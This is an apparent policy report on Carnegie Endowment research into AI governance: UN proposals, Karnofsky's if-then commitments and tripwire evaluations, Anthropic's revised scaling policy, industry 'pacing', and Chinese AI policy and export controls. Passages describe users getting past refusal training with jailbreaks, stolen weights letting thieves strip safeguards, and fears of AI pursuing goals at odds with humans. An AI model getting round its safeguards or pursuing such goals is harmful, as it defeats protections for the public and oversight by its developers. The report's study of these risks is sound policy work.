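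Guterres told the Security Council the next day that governments should use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also repeated his call for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The news accounts do not say whether the AI framework would also be binding, a question that would matter most to Csernatoni. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will take over the proposal with most of the time before its deadline remaining.

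Other ideas at the summit came closer to Klein and Patrick's models. French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and proposed requiring agreement with its principles for access to markets. His proposal, like the Financial Action Task Force, would use economic pressure to spread a small group's standards. Participants also suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies jointly give poorer countries access to computing power, much as health funds do with medicines.

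Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted protection without waiting for a global agreement. When asked, she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of sale. A small country might struggle to get such terms from a large AI company on its own, but several countries buying together would have a better chance.

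### Did the papers influence the UN?

There is no direct evidence that any of the three papers changed what governments or the UN did. The timing is evidence against a large effect on the Panel's creation. The UN's advisory body on AI had recommended something similar in December 2023, three months before Klein and Patrick published. Klein and Patrick cited that body's report as a sign that opinion was turning away from a single institution, so the UN had some influence on Carnegie's work. By August 2024 the Panel was already in drafts of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that UN members were negotiating.

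The best test of Carnegie's influence is a proposal that differed from what the UN was likely to do anyway. Pouget and colleagues made such a proposal, that scientists and governments write the UN report together, but the UN decided otherwise. Negotiators may still have read the paper and rejected its advice, or used its comparison of the three models to reach a different conclusion.

The proposal reached people who work on such institutions. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, summarized it while the OECD was a candidate to host the second report. Several of the paper's authors also had posts close to the decisions. Claire Dennis was an adviser to the UN Center for Policy Research, and Kwan Yee Ng had helped write the first safety report. If the paper helped the safety report continue, it may have done so through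 people like these, but their influence would be hard to separate from that of the governments and scientists who already wanted more reports.

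## What are if-then commitments, and what became of them?

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise to have specified protections in place if a model reaches a specified capability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in a paper that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024, when he was a visiting scholar at Carnegie California. By early 2026 a dozen AI companies had policies of roughly this kind, some older than the paper, and several governments required companies to publish them. But in February 2026 Anthropic, which had the first such policy, gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. In September 2026 its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down.

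Karnofsky worked on if-then commitments before he joined Carnegie. He had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and in 2023 he helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop such policies and argue for them. Anthropic published its policy that September, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in 2024. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, as Carnegie discloses on its *Holden Karnofsky* page.

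In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky described the move as a way to continue this work among people who knew international affairs and were outside his usual circle. He also wrote that he would have the world pause AI development if the decision were his. If-then commitments are much less demanding, since a developer has to slow down only when a model comes close to a stated danger.

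### How a commitment works

Each commitment has four parts. The tripwire is the capability that triggers the promise. Evaluations, or evals, are tests of whether a model is near that capability. The protections are measures that would keep the risk low, and enforcement means checking that the developer does what it promised.

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects the danger within a year will expect the protections to take effect by then, while a skeptic will expect the company to run some tests and carry on. The commitment places no new restrictions on models that lack the dangerous capability, so it shouldn't slow development before the risk appears.

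Karnofsky also thought commitments would help companies plan. A company that expects to reach a tripwire in two years knows how long it has to hire security staff and solve technical problems. If it can't release a powerful model without strong protections, it has a commercial reason to get good at building them.

### An example: advice on making a weapon

Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer also want to make one. Karnofsky worried that a future AI model could replace an expert adviser for anyone with access to it, for example by looking at a photo of someone's work and explaining what had gone wrong. He did not think the models of 2024 could do this, and he recognized that restrictions on materials such as synthetic DNA might stop an attacker, even one who had such a model.

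His tripwire was a model that would give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person would have a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

The ideal test would be to ask people like this to build the weapon, half of them with the model's help and half without, and compare the results. Since nobody can run that experiment, Karnofsky described three substitutes:

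- Volunteers could attempt harmless laboratory tasks that are about as hard, such as working with a germ that can't spread between people.
- A human expert could play the part of a future AI model and advise volunteers by text message. Researchers would learn which steps are hardest, and could turn the conversations into automated tests.
- The model could answer questions about chemistry and biology. This was the usual method in 2024 because it was quick and cheap. A model that failed was probably far from the tripwire, but a model that passed was not necessarily dangerous.

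Developers also need a margin of safety, because a model can improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy required testing each time a model's effective computation grew fourfold, and aimed to trigger the protections at one-sixth of the level that Anthropic associated with the danger. A model just below the trigger could grow fourfold before its next test and still reach only about two-thirds of that level.

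If the model reaches the tripwire, the developer needs two kinds of protection. The first keeps users from getting the dangerous advice. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users can often get around that training with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks. The developer could add a second AI system to monitor conversations, then hire a "red team" to attack the defenses, and release the model only if the team fails to break them.

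The other protection is security for the model's weights, since a thief who stole them could remove the refusal training. Karnofsky wanted security good enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal the weights, and pointed to guidelines from RAND, an American research organization, on what it takes to stop different kinds of attacker. A developer that couldn't provide both protections should not release the model or even store it. This would probably mean pausing development once the tests gave a warning. The same reasoning would rule out publishing the weights of such a model, though Karnofsky thought the benefits of open models might outweigh some lesser risks.

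Enforcement was the least developed part of if-then commitments. Under their policies, two of the three companies informed their boards about test results and planned for outside audits. Karnofsky expected more voluntary commitments over the next one to two years, followed by formal standards and independent audits. He thought governments might be able to base regulation on proven practices in as little as two years or so.

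### Six possible tripwires

The companies had not explained how they chose their tripwires. Karnofsky (2024) proposed criteria and six candidates in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He looked for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon, pose a plausible threat and require protections that take a long time to prepare. The threat also had to carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.

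This excluded many harmful uses of AI. Karnofsky thought that AI-assisted fraud, for example, might cause losses at first, but that banks would improve their defenses before the total became catastrophic.

He paired each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test a developer could in principle run within a year or so. If a model passed, the developer should assume it might have the dangerous capability. Tests that are easier to run would still be useful if no model could pass the limit eval without passing them first.

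| Tripwire: a model that could... | Limit eval |
|---|---|
| Guide a nonexpert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices use it on harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty |
| Help moderately funded state weapons programs match a top team of experts | People with some expertise use it on harmless tasks that normally need top experts |
| Raise a moderately funded state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Skilled hackers use it to attack organizations that have agreed to take part |
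| Find or exploit valuable software flaws far faster | Flaw-finding specialists get early access and measure any increase in their output |
| Make professional persuasion far cheaper | A randomized trial compares it with methods such as TV advertising |
| Do the work of a top company's AI research teams at similar cost, or greatly speed up AI progress | It attempts real research tasks, and the company tracks how fast its models improve |

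The test for state weapons programs has a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

Karnofsky considered the evidence for some tripwires weaker than for others. The COVID-19 pandemic cost trillions of dollars, so the possible damage from a biological weapon easily met his standard. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost an estimated $10 billion, and AI might help defenders as much as attackers, so he thought further analysis might not justify costly protections against AI hacking. The harm from AI persuasion was even harder to estimate, and he thought the best response might be to allow wide use of persuasive AI, because a ban would help whoever was willing to break it.

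The ability to do AI research was the most speculative tripwire and had the highest stakes. The top research teams probably had no more than a few hundred people each, and Karnofsky thought that AI able to replace them could be like adding hundreds of thousands more. Progress might then accelerate so much that the other dangers arrived at almost the same time. His proposed protections went beyond what a single company could provide, and included regulatory oversight and international coordination to prevent a race.

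### Releasing a policy early and revising it

Six days later, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended the companies' habit of publishing rough policies. Nuclear regulators estimate the odds of damage to a reactor core, and drug regulators ask for trials that measure defined effects on health. The risks of AI are broader and vaguer, and many involve models that don't exist yet. Karnofsky thought it could take decades to understand them as well as the risks of reactors and drugs.

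He therefore wanted companies to develop risk management as they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. He asked critics to worry less about rigor and more about how often companies revised their policies and whether they settled the questions they had left open. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) added that this was urgent because AI no longer had the stable, well-understood limits it used to have.

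Laws are harder to revise than company policies. Karnofsky suggested that legislatures could require companies to publish risk management practices without dictating the details, set up expert institutes with limited powers, or give courts general guidance on lawsuits over AI harms.

The weakness of this approach is that a company can use the same freedom to lower its standards, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has learned something or lost the will to keep them. Anthropic had already dropped its sixfold safety margin in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. The reason was fair, but the change left outsiders with one fewer number to hold the company to.

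### Objections and replies

Tests can show that a model has a capability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that current methods can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do or reliably forecast what later models will do. A model that fails a test might pass with better instructions, extra training or more tools.

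Karnofsky replied that skilled researchers should try hard to get the best performance out of the model, and that the protections should take effect early. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) developed a similar idea, using simpler capabilities that come before the dangerous one as a warning. Karnofsky conceded that no test would fully rule out a dangerous capability, and that people who thought catastrophe was close would probably find any such system too lax.

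A company might also reach a tripwire and find that nobody knows how to build the protection. Karnofsky recognized that the jailbreak problem was unsolved and might stay that way. This was partly why he wanted companies to commit early, and why the commitment included a delay. He added that strong security for model weights would help against many threats, including some nobody had thought of. But he warned that the commitments might not be good enough in time if AI became extremely dangerous within a few years.

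Competition was a harder problem, because a company that delays a model bears all the losses from the delay while its less careful rivals benefit. Karnofsky noted that almost every way of reducing AI risk has this problem. As a stopgap, he suggested an "escape clause" that would let a company abandon its commitment if a rival without one was close to building a more capable model. Under METR's suggested wording, the company would have to say publicly that continuing was no longer safe and press governments to restrain everyone. Karnofsky hoped the clause would not be needed soon, because the companies most likely to lead had all shown interest in such commitments.

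The escape clause protects the careful company more than the public, because the promise lapses when a reckless rival has made the situation most dangerous. Karnofsky himself wrote that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing toward large profits in the long run, and that the system would need regulation and probably international agreement.

### What companies and governments did

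The policies spread quickly. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Sixteen companies had promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024, so by this count at least four had not produced one.

Governments later introduced their own requirements. Anthropic (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice as rules that make developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Karnofsky had suggested something similar, that legislatures require companies to publish their practices but leave the details to them. The rules came at about the time he had predicted, but they are much less strict than a law that forbids releasing a model without particular protections.

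The Carnegie papers probably deserve only a little of the credit. The three leading companies had policies before Karnofsky published at Carnegie, and the laws drew on those policies. His larger contribution was his work with METR in 2023.

The weapons example became real in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the protections that its policy required for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The protections included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build the classifiers, and some other companies have adopted similar ones. Anthropic's account is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a company does, though it comes from the company itself.

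The tests worked less well than the protections. Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It had activated the protections as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking rivals and governments to do the same.

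### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that had committed it to pause training or release if it couldn't put the required protections in place. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to resist theft by well-equipped states moved to the second category. Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

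Its main argument was that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet. Semafor reported that an executive had told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the old policy's higher requirements alone. It cited RAND's judgment that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Meanwhile, the federal government had prioritized competitiveness and growth over safety.

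Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, led development of the new policy. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky's Carnegie papers had predicted that competition would strain voluntary promises, so he was consistent on that point. But he had also presented delay as part of the commitment, and the new policy largely removes that part.

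Anthropic still promises to hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and it has not yet matched them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong protections and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. For the most dangerous future models, it now begins with weaker protections and will raise them if its rivals raise theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

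In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to honor. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could have forced it to pause. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work.

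Their argument is convincing about honesty but less reassuring about safety, because reporting an unacceptable risk does not stop anyone from taking it. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

### From one company's pause to pacing the industry

Within months, Anthropic asked for rules that would bind everyone. According to The Decoder, in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay and the company released two policy frameworks, which called for binding audits of frontier models. Amodei wrote that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown that frontier AI posed real risks to cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow. Karnofsky had considered hacking one of the dangers with weaker evidence.

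On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). The request still had an if-then form, since it asked the government to help prepare for a slowdown, not to start one immediately.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for "pacing", a slowdown that did not depend on an "if". He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, which is close to the acceleration that Karnofsky's AI research tripwire described.

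In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had responded favorably to Amodei's plan.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing.

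### What pacing would require

In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, published days after Amodei's first essay, Leicht and Singer (2026) examined what it would take to carry out the idea. Both thought the companies had good reasons to want more time. Leicht pointed to repeated failures of safety measures and a growing number of incidents inside the companies.

Leicht thought the companies would first need to agree on what counts as paced development. They could limit what models can do, how much computing power is used to build them, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. Amodei had offered his ideas, but the rest of the industry had said little of substance about them. A limit on capabilities would face the same problem of ambiguous tests that troubled Anthropic. A limit on computing power would be easier to measure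 but, as Panda pointed out, better training methods can get around it.

The companies would also need a way to check compliance. Leicht considered embedded evaluators the most obvious choice: independent experts who would have access to a company's unreleased models, records and internal messages, and could investigate incidents. Government agencies could do some of the checking, or companies could inspect one another. Outside evaluators would partly answer Karpf's objection if the companies could not choose what the evaluators saw or published.

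The government would also have to consent. Companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. Leicht wanted the government to remove such barriers, write the industry's standard into law so that no company could defect, and eventually seek agreement abroad. He warned that if a single major developer refused to slow down, the risk could remain almost as high. As of September, Donald Trump had shown no interest, Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, and Beijing had rejected a slowdown. Scott Singer was somewhat more hopeful about Washington, because the government and the AI companies still worked closely together on national security despite their public disputes.

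Singer put more weight on verification. Like the nearly 1,400 employees who had by then signed the July statement, he thought that companies that don't trust one another need tools to prove what they are doing. But the science is young, and he wrote that it is not yet clear what is technically possible or which tools would be most useful. Until such tools exist, a company that slows down will have to rely largely on its rivals' word that they have too.

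## How does Carnegie study Chinese AI policy and the rivalry with the United States?

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears people argue that the United States can't slow AI development unless China does, and that China won't. He adds that people in the AI industry often defend their view of American strategy just after admitting that they aren't experts on China.

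Carnegie's China AI Initiative tries to provide expertise on Chinese AI policy. Matt Sheehan, Scott Singer and their colleagues have found that scholars, journalists and companies played a large part in shaping China's AI rules, and that influential people in China increasingly worry about catastrophic AI risks. They have found much less support in China for slowing AI development.

### Working backward from a rule

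In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) calls his method reverse engineering. He starts with the final text of a regulation, breaks it into its terms, ideas and requirements, and looks for the source of each. Unusual terms are the easiest to trace. The Chinese Communist Party uses state newspapers to signal its priorities, so the number of articles that mention a term is a rough guide to official interest in it.

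Sheehan describes the policy process as a funnel with four layers:

1. A new technology, business model or social problem creates a need for policy.
2. The party's ideology and President Xi Jinping's priorities determine how officials understand the problem and which solutions they rule out.
3. Scholars, scientists, journalists and company lobbyists debate what to do.
4. Ministries and party bodies turn some of these ideas into rules.

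Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. In 2023 Sheehan thought the last two layers had mattered most for AI. He saw no sign that Xi had personally directed the regulations, since state media had not credited Xi with them and they lacked the uncompromising style of Xi's other interventions. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because Xi could have been involved without anyone reporting it.

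### China's first three sets of AI rules

Sheehan applied the method to three regulations drafted by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. The industry and police ministries also signed the first two, and the market regulator signed the first.

| Regulation | What prompted it | Some of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2021) | News apps that let software choose the stories | Manual control of "hot topics"; a right to turn recommendations off; fair pay and rest for workers scheduled by algorithm |
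| "Deep synthesis," or synthetic media (2022) | Face-swapping videos | Labels on content that might mislead people; no fake news |
| Generative AI (2023 draft) | ChatGPT | "True and accurate" training data and output |

Control of information was a central aim of all three regulations, but it doesn't explain everything in them. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the first two back to their origins.

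The term "algorithmic recommendation" was rare in state media until late 2016. That December, the founder of ByteDance told a business magazine that its popular news app, Toutiao, did not need an editor-in-chief. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for promoting a story, but Toutiao had given that decision to software. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, soon published an editorial arguing that an age of algorithms needed editors even more. The paper's website ran attacks on recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days in September 2017, and the following April the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

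The pressure to protect workers came from outside the government. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery apps set such short delivery times that drivers ran red lights, and that some had died. The article, which drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists, caused a public outcry. Advisers who worked on the regulation told Sheehan that it covered workers because of this outcry.

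Tencent, the owner of WeChat, supplied the name of the second regulation. Officials had been planning rules on "deepfakes" until the company published a report in May 2020 that proposed the more neutral term "deep synthesis". The term had never appeared in state media before, but by January 2022 it was in the title of the CAC's draft. The report's influence may also have hurt Tencent, because the regulators adopted its broader definition, which included AI-generated text. Sheehan could not establish how the term reached the regulators.

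The most lasting result was the algorithm registry, in which companies file information about their algorithms, including the data used to train them. The registry began as a simple record, but in 2023 regulators started to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough, which made it work more like a licensing system. New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies may have inspired the registry, since an expert had mentioned it while advising the CAC.

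Sheehan's evidence is strongest where he relies on published texts, since anyone who reads Chinese can check when a term appeared. His account of the delivery workers is especially convincing because the magazine article, the timing of the government's response and the advisers' recollections are all consistent. The drafting process is harder to trace because the CAC may consult more than 100 experts on one regulation, mostly in private. To identify which CAC bureau wrote a draft, Sheehan had to infer it from which office collected public comments.

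Sheehan also hoped the method would help predict policy, but the results have been mixed. In 2023 he expected a draft of a comprehensive national AI law in late 2023 or 2024. His July 2026 summary of China's rules covers companion chatbots, AI agents and labels for AI content, but does not mention such a law. He was right that the CAC might lose some of its leading role, though he thought the science ministry might gain from this. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, he later reported hearing that China's leaders had instead chosen the economic planning agency to coordinate AI policy. He warned readers to treat that account with considerable caution.

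The final rules on generative AI came out soon after his 2023 paper and were much less strict than the draft. In Carnegie's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), Singer and Sheehan argued that Chinese leaders favor control when they feel technologically strong and growth when they feel behind. After ChatGPT appeared, the leaders wanted Chinese companies to catch up, so they gave them more freedom. The success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek restored the leaders' confidence, and they promised to improve the country's AI laws. If this pattern holds, Beijing would be least willing to restrain its companies when the American lead looks largest.

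### Changing views of AI safety

Those early rules had little to do with the catastrophic risks that worry many Western researchers. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) argued that concern about these risks was spreading from China's leading scientists to its policymakers.

Sheehan began with Gao Wen, the head of a major AI laboratory and the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the party's Politburo. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper warning that AI able to improve itself would be catastrophic without strong countermeasures. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined Western colleagues in a similar warning in 2023. Academics have more influence on Chinese AI policy than company executives do, so he treated these statements as politically important.

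The main evidence from the party itself was a clause from the July 2024 Third Plenum, a meeting of party leaders that sets economic and social policy about every five years. The clause called for a system to oversee AI safety, but the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so it might have referred to censorship or cybersecurity. Sheehan concluded that the leaders meant large-scale dangers to the public, because the clause came in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological threats, while AI-generated content had a separate section.

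That reading is persuasive, but it doesn't show which dangers they had in mind. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while a *People's Daily* article discussed the safety of large AI models. Sheehan also recognized that China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks partly because its officials feared exclusion from international rulemaking.

He suggested watching for a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared as that counterpart in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest saw it as a victory for people in China who had long warned of catastrophe, and as evidence that ideas about safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. They did not assume that the association had much power in China. As a test, they proposed watching whether top leaders at a Shanghai conference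 that July would engage seriously with frontier AI safety and make concrete commitments.

Sheehan's own surveys are a useful check on the argument. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, he asked about a dozen people in Chinese AI policy to rank a list of risks over the next decade. Job losses rose from sixth of seven to second, just behind misinformation. In 2026 even this group ranked every other risk, including catastrophic risk, far lower. Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific" and warns that the answers may not reflect what participants really think.

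### Skepticism or rejection?

The hardest test of Chinese concern came in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for pacing frontier AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also urged Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centers outside China. The Chinese foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script".

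Two months later, Sheehan and Zhuang argued that this was not a rejection of pacing itself. Officials and state newspapers had mostly attacked what Amodei wrote about China. Officials had not responded to earlier statements that summer about slowing down, including the one by AI company employees in July. The contrast supports their interpretation, although officials may simply have paid more attention to a detailed plan from a famous executive.

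Sheehan and Zhuang also read China's technology and business press, much of which described the American debate without taking sides. Chinese skeptics tended to question Amodei's motives or whether a slowdown was practical, as many Americans had. In private conversations, some influential people in Chinese AI policy expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang did not claim that China's policy community had embraced the idea.

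Readers can check the official statements and press articles, but the evidence of private interest in pacing comes from unnamed people. They may be more open to the idea than most of their colleagues, or may have told American researchers what they thought the Americans wanted to hear.

On November 16, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But the article didn't call for slowing AI development, and it may reflect the journal's view more than a change in policy.

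On December 2, Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" and that vague worries should not hold AI back. Faisal (2026) writes in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao instead wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy. Sheehan had used a 2021 paper by Gao as an early sign of concern. Gao's two positions are compatible, since someone can fear uncontrolled AI and still think safety research is a better answer than delay. A warning about catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that a person is willing to slow down.

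### Private talks with Chinese experts

Besides reading and interviewing, Carnegie brings American and Chinese experts together. It says that Singer convenes Track II dialogues on AI and that the wider initiative hosts discussions among experts from both countries and elsewhere. These are in addition to the 2024 meetings that Carnegie mentioned in its annual report.

Carnegie does not list the participants, dates, topics or results on the initiative's page, so outsiders can't tell how close the Chinese participants are to decision-makers, how freely they speak or whether their government acts on anything they hear. Such talks depend partly on privacy, because a Chinese adviser who discussed a slowdown in public could be accused of helping the Americans.

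In his account of AI and jobs, Sheehan uses private contacts for an explanation he might have missed in the documents. Several influential policy people told him independently that a 2024 dispute over robotaxis in Wuhan had made officials take job losses from AI seriously. One person also told him that taxi drivers had paralyzed the service by repeatedly ordering robotaxis and canceling at the last minute, but he searched online and found no record of this.

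In July 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI, Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) set out his view of what such talks could achieve. He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel", meaning that each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own reasons, whatever the other did. The two countries would exchange some information about new threats and ways of testing for dangerous capabilities, and unofficial "Track II" talks would cover less sensitive subjects.

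Some of this information could also help a rival build better AI. Sheehan's rule is to share methods that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. China could offer its experience with registering and testing models, although he doesn't want Americans to copy its controls on speech.

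Sheehan does not expect the two sides to trust each other. If Chinese officials said they were testing for a danger, the Americans could not take their word for it. But detailed discussion often shows whether someone has thought seriously about a problem, which helps predict what they will do. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach may not be enough.

Another member of the initiative, Lucy Luo, has proposed an AI hotline between the two governments that would avoid the faults of earlier crisis lines. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that the governments agreed to something similar in September. They announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said this was China's position too.

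In November, after meeting Xi again, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting added little detail.

### Chips and computing power

The technology program's work on export controls covers competition between the two countries. Its main authors in 2025 were Sam Winter-Levy and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary.

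The first issue was the AI diffusion rule, a Biden administration plan to control where companies could send advanced AI chips. In May 2025, when the Trump administration seemed about to repeal the rule, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) published *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, which advised officials on what to do next. They described the rule as an attempt to balance three priorities: control over advanced technology, promotion of American products, and leverage for deals with individual countries. Any replacement would face the same conflicts. Strict limits reduce American companies' sales and may send customers to Chinese suppliers, while unrestricted sales leave the government with less to bargain with.

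In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Trump could still preserve the American lead. The H200 was less powerful than chips with Nvidia's latest design, according to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, and China might not allow the imports. Beijing had already told companies to stop buying an earlier Nvidia chip, the H20, over security concerns, which gave Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei some relief from competition.

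Other analysts were more worried about the change in policy. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) thought the administration might be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability with Beijing. By contrast, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will not keep China from developing advanced AI. Both could be right, since controls may delay Chinese companies without stopping them.

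Controls on shipments also leave a gap, because a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center abroad without importing chips. Noah Tan, the former Gaither fellow, argued in a Carnegie article on cloud computing that if Washington keeps restricting China's access to frontier AI, it will eventually have to restrict cloud access too. Part of the industry agrees, as Amodei has demanded a crackdown on remote access to data centers.

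Chip policy complicates the work on safety. Amodei thinks the American lead over China determines how much American companies can slow down, so export controls make pacing more feasible. But the same controls give Chinese officials a reason to doubt that pacing is about safety. Sheehan wants to keep the subjects apart, and thinks Americans should leave the dialogue if China only offers safety measures in exchange for chips. He argues that a government making a grudging concession would not do the sustained work that safety requires. But Americans can't separate the subjects on their own, and Chinese state media already treat them as a single issue.

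### Is Chinese talk of safety sincere?

Some Western analysts think Carnegie's researchers read too much into Chinese statements about safety. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined the standards behind a safety pledge signed by 17 Chinese AI companies. Ten of the companies had contributed to the standards, as had two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. The standards list bad international publicity for China as a possible national security risk. The China Media Project concluded that the pledge was mainly a party-led effort that put political security first. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes AI safety in China as a form of political control.

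China's diplomacy can also look tactical. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) reported that Beijing launched its own international AI organization in July 2026. The 29 founding members included Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union. A government might use the language of safety to win influence in such a body, or to make American chip controls look selfish.

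Chinese commentators make the same accusation against Americans. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted experts in *Global Times* who thought Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on the two governments to hold direct talks on pacing. A column in Jewish World Review argued that China already took the risks seriously, and that the difficulty was persuading its officials that safety was not a pretext for holding China back. It cited figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Such research is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a speech is, though the government may ignore it.

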